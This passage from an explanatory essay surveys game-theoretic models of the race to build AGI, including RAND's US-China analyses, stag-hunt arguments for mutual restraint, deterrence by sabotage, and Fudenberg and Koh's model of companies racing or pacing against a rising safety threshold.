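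The argument depends on the rival going ahead whatever the company does. In this example, two companies would each get 0 if neither built AGI, and a company that built it alone would get −2, so staying out together is also an equilibrium. If both build and are equally likely to win, each gets −5 on average, which makes this a stag hunt. For staying out to be worthwhile, a company has to be at least 60 percent confident that the other will stay out too. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, 4 percent is enough, so a worse catastrophe makes restraint much easier if the rival's choice is still open. Tan replies to this kind of objection that the race has already begun and that a rival's acceleration is the default. That may accurately describe what the companies expect. If it does, racing is the equilibrium they are in, but it may not be the only one possible.

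### The United States and China

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published two analyses that model the race between the United States and China starting from a prisoner's dilemma. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), lets each country develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both go at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

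Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one in four. Each country then has these expected payoffs.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 6 | 6 |
| This country alone accelerates (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| The other country alone accelerates (S) | 3 | 1 |

With a shared cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate. With a cost of 3 the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable as well. What matters is whether c is greater than the improvement in a country's prospects from accelerating alone, which is

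(0.5 − x)(A − B),

or 2 in this example. Some analysts reply that the real danger is well above that line, so that governments already face a stag hunt.

Even then, both countries can end up accelerating. The confidence p* that a country needs in the other's restraint before it will hold back is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, or two-thirds when c is 3. It falls as the danger grows but never reaches zero, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still faces the full shared danger and has a worse chance of being first. This result follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues say further work could change. If it did add danger, a country might prefer to hold back even against an accelerating rival.

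The countries must also agree about the danger. Suppose the United States rates the danger at 3 and China rates it at 1. China then accelerates whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, accelerates too. If even one government thinks the danger is small, racing is the only equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a shared view of the risks and ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

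RAND's second analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes more hostile actions. In a single round, cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then added the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each made the rivalry worse. Only the last extension leaves room for cooperation. If misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI together pose a large enough threat to both countries, they could have reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

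### Making restraint pay

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down needs outside support. In a single round, verification alone isn't enough, because a developer gains by accelerating even when it has proof that its rival is holding back.

A penalty for accelerating could provide it, as the inspector's fine did in the earlier example. Tan proposes legal liability for the developer and calculates that it must reach twice each player's own loss from a catastrophe. Such liability is hard to make credible for the worst outcomes, because a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit if it expects nobody to be left to sue. Liability could still discourage the company from risks that might also end in a smaller disaster.

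Tan also proposes sharing the prize. Suppose, in the example with a shared cost of 1, that the country that reaches AGI first has agreed to give the other a quarter of its 10. The first now gets 7.5 and the second 4.5. Accelerating alone yields 5.75, slightly less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, and restraint is the better choice only for a country that is at least 75 percent confident the other will also show restraint. The winner must also keep its promise to share after it has become much more powerful than the loser.

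Gan found that open publication would have a similar effect on companies. If every company published its research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest mergers in some circumstances, or a cautious public AGI project that would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

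### When the same developers meet again

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers choose only once in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Real developers make new decisions every month and can respond to each other. Suppose two of them are conditional cooperators, like those in Skyrms's example, and each round of their prisoner's dilemma is followed by another with probability δ.

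If both keep cooperating, each expects R in every round, for a total of R / (1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and then, because the other defects for good, P in every later round, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

which is the same as

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of 5 for T, 4 for R and 2 for P, this gives the threshold of one in three. When the chance of another round is exactly 1/3, a game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, and cooperating and defecting each yield an average total of 6. Players who discount later payoffs need a higher chance of another round to sustain cooperation, because later punishment matters less to them.

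Always defecting is still an equilibrium, so the players also need some trust in each other. If each player either cooperates conditionally or always defects, the chance of another round affects how confident each must be that the other is a conditional cooperator.

| Chance of another round | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% |

Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain many other equilibria, including some in which they cooperate only part of the time, so they may also disagree about which one to adopt.

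Players can punish a defection only after they detect it. If it stays hidden for L rounds, the defector gets T in each of them, and cooperation is stable only if δ^L is at least 1/3, where δ is the chance of another round. With monthly rounds, δ must be at least 76 percent if detection takes four months and at least 91 percent if it takes a year.

Unlike the usual repeated game, a race to AGI awards its main prize only once. Abraham and colleagues modelled countries that invest round after round until AGI arrives. If accelerating doesn't change what the countries earn before AGI arrives, the condition for cooperation is the same as before, except that δ is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in the current round. With a shared cost of 1, a country that defects gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, when both are accelerating. Mutual restraint gives each country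 6, so it can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one-half. If accelerating alone also earns a country an extra 0.5 in the round when it defects, for example from selling better AI, the chance must be below one-third. If it earns an extra 1, the threat that the other country will accelerate in response can't sustain restraint, whatever the chance.

Cooperation also becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows the date of AGI in advance, so cooperation is possible while it seems far off. But if both countries can foresee a time when AGI is likely to arrive before either could retaliate, the agreement may start to fail well before then.

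## Arguments that mutual restraint between AI powers is also stable

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared danger turns the race into a stag hunt, and several writers argue that the real danger is that large. Most of them discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a country lost control of such a system, the disaster would ruin that country along with everyone else, so a country whose rival holds back could do worse by racing than by holding back too. Political scientists often call this kind of stag hunt a trust dilemma.

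### How dangerous winning has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the argument with a small model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. The side that builds it first loses control with probability p, in which case each side loses D. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first.

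A side that races alone gets (1 − p)W − pD on average. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if this is less than 0, which is the case when

p > W / (W + D).

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control has to be above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the chance only has to be above 1 percent.

The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for superintelligence. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

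The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, because nobody loses a race against a rival that holds back. The essay concludes that the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and the chance of losing control is 20 percent.

| | Losing the race costs 10 | Losing the race costs 50 |
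|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This side alone races | −10 | −10 |
| Both race | −18 | −34 |
| The other side alone races | −26 | −58 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | 44% | 71% |

Ash's fear is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence that the rival is holding back, but in this example it doesn't justify racing once that evidence exists.

The model also assumes that holding back has no downside. A reader commenting on the essay objected that superintelligence might let people live far longer, so a leader who expects to die without it has something to lose by waiting. The author replied that government leaders do not think this way, though heads of AI companies might. The author added that if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, and the danger is very small, both sides prefer racing over mutual restraint, so there is no coordination failure. But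 if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraint can become the better choice whatever the rival does.

### The case for racing, turned against itself

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the assumptions behind such proposals and argues that they imply racing is a mistake. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, without which there would be much less to win. The second is that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival, which is the only reason to expect rivals to race.

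A superintelligence would be decisive only if it appeared too suddenly for rivals to catch up and neutralised their nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see a project to build one as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second assumption. The racing country might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

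A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it, and the sudden progress that gave it this military advantage would leave little time to develop controls. If the controls did work, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

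Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the second player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is at least 11 percent confident that the other will. They infer that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

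Another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. Building is then less risky than waiting, so the United States builds. It would wait only if it were at least 90 percent confident in China's restraint. The two examples show that restraint could be stable, but they don't estimate the real payoffs, so they leave open how much trust it would take.

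The danger of war is also in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing too, but gives reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring a smaller advantage, and war would be less likely. Katzke and Futerman's argument would then be much weaker, and countries competing for that smaller advantage could still be in the prisoner's dilemma that RAND described.

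### When pausing is the best response

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for two states to pause. In its model, each state chooses once between pausing and racing, and four quantities determine the payoffs.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
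- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is C. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, which can be a much greater loss than the gain from winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is low, even a small head start nearly guarantees victory.

A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so if only one state races, the capability gap shifts by 0.15 in its favour. If both states make the same choice, the gap stays at Δ and the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

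In this model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. The model therefore describes a slower, safer race better than it does a permanent ban.

If two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If one races alone instead, it wins 82 percent of the time. When C is 3, each of those wins is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40, so racing alone yields only 0.33 on average. The table gives a state's payoffs for this case and two others.

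| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state alone races | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| The other state alone races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Equilibria | Both race | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it pauses if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it pauses even if its rival races. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85 here), B be (1 − s)/σ, and L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The thresholds are

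C = (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and

C = (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For the two equal states, these values are 1.59 and 8.86. When C is between them, the game is a stag hunt, and the confidence a state needs that the other will pause falls quickly as C rises. It must be 79 percent confident if C is 2, 48 percent if C is 3, and 20 percent if C is 5.

Now give one state a head start of 0.2, so that it wins 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice.

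| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.59 | Any | 3.56 |
| Even if the rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

If C is 2, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. They call the other three Safe Harmony, in which both states pause; Preemption, in which both race; and Trust, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are each stable.

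Trust matters most when the race is close. With these values for W and σ, the stag hunt disappears once the leader is more than about 0.13 ahead. With a lead of 0.2, both states pause if C is above 3.56, whether or not they trust each other. If C is lower, the laggard won't pause however much it trusts the leader, unless the payoffs or its view of the danger change.

Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. For equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91. Raising σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16.

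### The 15 percent, and who believes it

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. These answers concern advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing and assumes that pausing removes all risk. If racing gives the same advantage in speed but carries a 5 percent risk, C must be at least 6.8 for two equal states to be able to pause together, compared with 1.59 at a 15 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, C must be about 38.

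Governments also act on the danger they perceive, and each may trust its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose C is 3 and each of two equal states thinks its own system has a 1 percent chance of escaping control and its rival's has a 15 percent chance. Each then values racing alone at 0.78 and a joint pause at 0.50. If its rival races, it values racing at 0.26 and pausing at −0.19. Both states therefore race, and each considers only the other reckless. If the risk is really 15 percent for both systems, each state gets −0.03.

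Two of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe remain even if a country can control its system. A rival has at least as much reason to attack a project that will succeed, and a well-controlled superintelligence still concentrates power. Governments can also change their minds about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. However, their evidence about governments comes mainly from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and write that his administration has since shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

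A more serious problem is that states in the model can only pause or race. Suppose they could choose any level of safety, and C is 3 again. Against a completely safe rival, a state that accepts a 2 percent risk wins 55 percent of the time and gets 0.506 on average, slightly more than the 0.5 from complete safety. The rival then gains by cutting its own safety too. Under the model's formulas, the only equilibrium for two equal states has a risk of 20 percent and a payoff of −0.20 each. Complete safety becomes stable once C reaches 4, but it is then the only equilibrium, so equal states with these values are no longer in a stag hunt.

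This is the ratchet effect that Armstrong and colleagues described. Roussel and colleagues defend the simpler choice as closer to how governments decide, but suggest adding a third option in which a state continues development with more attention to safety. The objection has less force against a ban on superintelligence, because a country either builds superintelligence or does not. But developers approach it through stronger and stronger models, and they may disagree about which model crosses the line. The calculation suggests that a limit both sides can recognise would be more stable than a promise to be careful, since a state can weaken its precautions gradually.

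Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic. He argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players if its payoffs meet the usual conditions, and that it is harder to coordinate than past arms control in most of the eight respects he compares. A computer has checked his proofs about such games, but they don't establish whether racing pays more against a rival that holds back, and Katzke and Futerman deny that it does.

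### How talk of a race can start one

People also hurry in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, so the hurry of companies and governments does not show that mutual restraint is unstable. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities that compete to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing is no evidence that a city gains by winning. Grace objects to using the race to justify imposing great risks on others, and to giving up on coordination because rivals are assumed never to stop.

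*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that either an actual race or talk of one could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. The stag hunt explains how talk alone could have these effects. In the example with equal states and a C of 3, a state pauses if it is at least 48 percent confident that its rival will. Suppose the American government puts the chance that China will pause at 60 percent, and a year of speeches about the race lowers its estimate to 40 percent. The United States now does best to race, although China has done nothing new. When China sees this, it has good reason to race too, which makes the claims in the speeches appear correct.

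Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a series of Cambridge University essays that give the same warning. Talk of a race can also change how people see the payoffs. An article in Lawfare criticizes such talk for presenting every policy choice as a zero-sum sprint. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so officials who see AI this way will not look for an outcome that both countries would prefer.

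Rendall and colleagues think this could happen between the United States and China. In their view, China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, but it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they compare technology companies that lobby on it with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats. The idea has also influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links it to the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably take such limits as a sign that the United States was racing.

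It is hard to tell how much of the competition comes from rhetoric. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited number of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Rhetoric can start a race only if restraint was possible to begin with, because in a prisoner's dilemma both countries would race regardless of how they spoke about each other.

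### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries could deter each other from racing without trusting each other. They worried that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

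The threat of sabotage works like the inspector's fine in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when C is 1, a state gets 0.57 by racing alone and 0.50 from a joint pause. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with 0, a 13 percent chance of it is enough to make racing alone worth less on average than the joint pause.

The main objection is that neither side can see clearly when to strike. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal for relying on red lines that are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also objects that rivals cannot observe enough. This matters because a threat deters racing only if a country that stops is safer from attack than one that carries on. If rivals cannot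 tell the two apart, they may sabotage a country that has paused, so it gains little by pausing. In the example, if a paused country has a 10 percent chance of being sabotaged by mistake, the chance of sabotage needed to deter racing rises from 13 to 21 percent.

The threat could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

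Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. They argue that governments should therefore try to make those threats more stable. Mutual sabotage is also the equilibrium of Root's single-round model. If the rivals are heading toward mutual sabotage anyway, clear red lines would help, but each side would have to let the other see enough of its AI projects to know that it had not crossed them.

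## A model in which AI companies can settle on either racing or pacing

The threat of sabotage is one reason not to race, and another is that a rival may respond by racing too. In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of when the second reason alone could keep two AI companies to a safe pace without government intervention. Unlike the developers in most earlier race models, these companies can change speed at any moment and can see what the other is doing. If racing is not very dangerous, they cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is very dangerous, always racing is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the companies are in a stag hunt.

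### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a company that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A company that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time. It rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. If g is one-half, safety work keeps up with companies that develop at half speed. Pacing means staying on the threshold by developing at speed g.

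The danger depends on the frontier, which is the capability of the more advanced company. There is no risk at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that either rises with the distance from the threshold or stays constant. A company that is behind adds nothing to the danger and cannot reduce it by slowing down. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because the hazard lasts until safety work catches up.

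Until a disaster happens, company i with rival j earns profits at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two capabilities. A company's own development at full speed makes its profits grow at the rate α, and its rival's development at full speed lowers that growth by β. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. The companies discount later profits at the rate r, which must be higher than α − β.

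Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with the values below. They don't say how long a unit of time is, but the numbers are easier to picture if one unit is ten years.

| | Value in the example | If a unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of safety work, g | 1/2 | Half the speed of a race |
| Growth from a company's own racing, α | 2 | 20% a year |
| Growth lost to a racing rival, β | 1 | 10% a year |
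| Discount rate, r | 3 | 30% a year |

### Effective hazard

In a race, the hazard usually rises as the frontier moves away from the threshold. To compare this changing hazard with the gain in profits, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ. It is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the changing hazard.

Suppose the companies are level at the threshold and each now earns profits at a rate of 1. The two joint plans are then worth

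pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Both formulas use the standard present value of a growing income, which is its current level divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Racing brings faster growth, but the hazard acts like a higher discount rate because the companies may not survive to earn later profits.

The effective hazard measures how much the danger matters to the companies. It can be low even when a race is nearly certain to end badly, because companies that heavily discount the future care little about a disaster that is probably far off. In this model, a race that never stops always ends in disaster eventually.

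### The two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

| Effective hazard | Always racing | Pacing | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Cannot last | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | An equilibrium | An equilibrium | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium | Above 1 |

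The lower cutoff is the effective hazard at which racing together is worth as much to each company as pacing together. It equals (1 − g)(α − β), the amount that racing together adds to the growth of each company's profits. Below this cutoff, both companies prefer a joint race. They also can't hold each other to a slower pace, because a company that races alone does at least as well as in a joint race. It faces the same danger, since the frontier is the same as if both were racing, and a slower rival takes less of its profits.

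The upper cutoff comes from the case where a company leads a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader is at the threshold and slows to speed g, it avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up (1 − g)α of growth. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is larger than this loss. In that case, always racing is no longer a best response to a rival that always races.

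The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, which is the growth a company gains when its rival slows to the safe pace. In the middle region, slowing down is worthwhile only with that gain. The less rivals harm each other's profits, the narrower the range of risks that produces a stag hunt.

### The example in numbers

In the example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. If a unit of time is ten years, a race that starts at the threshold has a 33 percent chance of ending in disaster within five years and an 80 percent chance within ten. The effective hazard is only 0.9, or 9 percent a year, because the companies discount the future so heavily that the early, safer years count most.

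The example's effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. From a tie at the threshold, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448. On the ten-year scale, these equal 4 and about 3.4 years of present profits. Both companies would be better off pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium if each is sure that the other will always race.

Fudenberg and Koh then give one company a small lead of 0.1. The leader is at the threshold and earns about 35 percent more than its rival. If it slows to the safe pace, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the ten-year scale. If the rival keeps racing after that, the leader has to race too. Its payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout, so it does better not to slow down.

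If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.3699 to the leader. Compared with racing throughout, slowing down gains the leader 0.025 if the rival paces and loses it 0.005 if the rival races, so slowing down is better if the leader is at least 17 percent confident that the rival will pace. A leader with a bigger lead gives up more by slowing down and waits longer for joint pacing to begin.

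| Leader's profits compared with the rival's | Slowing down, rival keeps racing | Slowing down, rival then paces | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% higher | 0.3396 | 0.3699 | 17% |
| 82% higher | 0.3368 | 0.3534 | 48% |
| 146% higher | 0.3352 | 0.3444 | Never enough |

Racing throughout is worth 0.3448 in every row. In the last row, the leader prefers to race even if it is certain that the rival would pace after catching up. The required confidence falls towards zero as the lead shrinks, because a company that sees its rival's speed at once can try slowing down and return to racing before it has lost much. Companies that are nearly level and can watch each other closely can therefore test, at little risk, whether the other will pace.

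The companies also need to start early enough. If they have already raced past the threshold, they must pause and remain in danger until safety work catches up. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that point, the wait would be so long and dangerous that both prefer to keep racing. On the ten-year scale, they would reach that point after about 13 years of racing, with only a 7 percent chance of surviving that long.

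### The threat of renewed racing

Joint pacing lasts only if a company cannot profit by speeding up. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a company that falls behind races until it has caught up. Because its rival reacts at once, a company that speeds up from a tie cannot open a lead. Joint pacing gives way to a joint race, and the payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3448.

A harsher strategy can also sustain pacing. Like the conditional cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each company paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each company as a joint race. The result also holds for many other profit formulas.

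Such a threat is believable only if the company would carry it out. In the middle region it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff the threat is less believable, because a leader would rather slow down than race forever, but companies there have enough reason to pace without it.

Cooperation that suits both companies can still be unsafe. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the companies are patient enough that α exceeds r plus the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies could then take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both could earn more this way than by pacing, while knowingly accepting a risk of disaster. This can't happen in the example because its companies discount too heavily, but in other cases companies could agree on speed without agreeing to stay at the threshold.

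### Faster safety research and more patient companies

Faster safety work has two opposing effects. It keeps a racing company closer to the threshold, so the effective hazard falls. It also makes pacing faster, which leaves less to gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first if the hazard rises steadily with distance or levels off. Faster safety work can therefore move companies from racing to pacing, but not from pacing to racing.

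More patient companies also find pacing more attractive, because the worst dangers of a race come late and patient companies give them more weight. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience does not change the regions. The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example at a time.

| | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.90 | 0.50 and 1.00 | Racing or pacing |
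| Safety work at a quarter of racing speed | 1.19 | 0.75 and 1.50 | Racing or pacing |
| Safety work at three-quarters of racing speed | 0.54 | 0.25 and 0.50 | Pacing |
| Discount rate of 2 | 1.12 | 0.50 and 1.00 | Pacing |
| Discount rate of 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 and 1.00 | Racing |

On the ten-year scale, the last two discount rates are 20 and 100 percent a year. A company that needs to raise money within months may behave as if its discount rate were very high, which would make it a poor partner in an agreement to pace.

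Better safety research does not always rule out racing. If the hazard rose by less than 4 for each unit of distance, instead of 6.4, racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety work came to the speed of a race. When the two speeds were close, the companies would give up very little by pacing, but a company that expected its rival to race would still race.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

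So far, each company has seen the other's capability immediately. But AI companies usually have internal models more advanced than those they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new model stays hidden for a fixed time L. The rival learns of the new model only when the company deploys it, and the model brings in no profit and causes no danger before then.

If a company secretly races for a time L before its rival can respond, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up, because neither company can go faster than full speed. A longer delay makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting.

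Whether the lag matters depends on the risk. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing ahead is too dangerous even for a company that nobody catches. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard also has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing can last only when the lag is at most a critical length L*.

The worked example does not meet that last condition, because its hazard keeps rising with distance. Even if the rival never noticed, secret racing would be worth 0.3998, slightly less than the 0.4 from pacing. To show the effect of the lag, the table assumes instead that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. It keeps the other numbers and uses the ten-year scale.

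| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 10 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

The companies can tolerate a few years of secrecy halfway up the middle region, but only a few months near the bottom. The exact lengths depend on the made-up scale, so if profits and risks changed ten times as fast, ten months would become one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator based inside the company.

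With a lag, a joint race is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of risk, even above the upper cutoff. If two companies are evenly matched and one races, the other cannot lower the frontier by slowing down, so it would give up profits without becoming any safer. High risk therefore makes pacing possible but does not guarantee that two evenly matched companies will pace.

Shorter lags do not always help either. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published a month earlier, models two companies that cannot restart development once they stop and that learn of a rival's stop only after a lag. If the lag is long, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. If it is short enough, and rational companies know that their rivals are rational too, every equilibrium ends with both companies stopping. But each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. When the companies also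 suspect that a rival might never stop, a somewhat shorter lag can leave each with so little to lose by waiting that an agreement to stop together collapses. An even shorter lag restores the agreement, because a company that stops first then soon gets its rival to follow.

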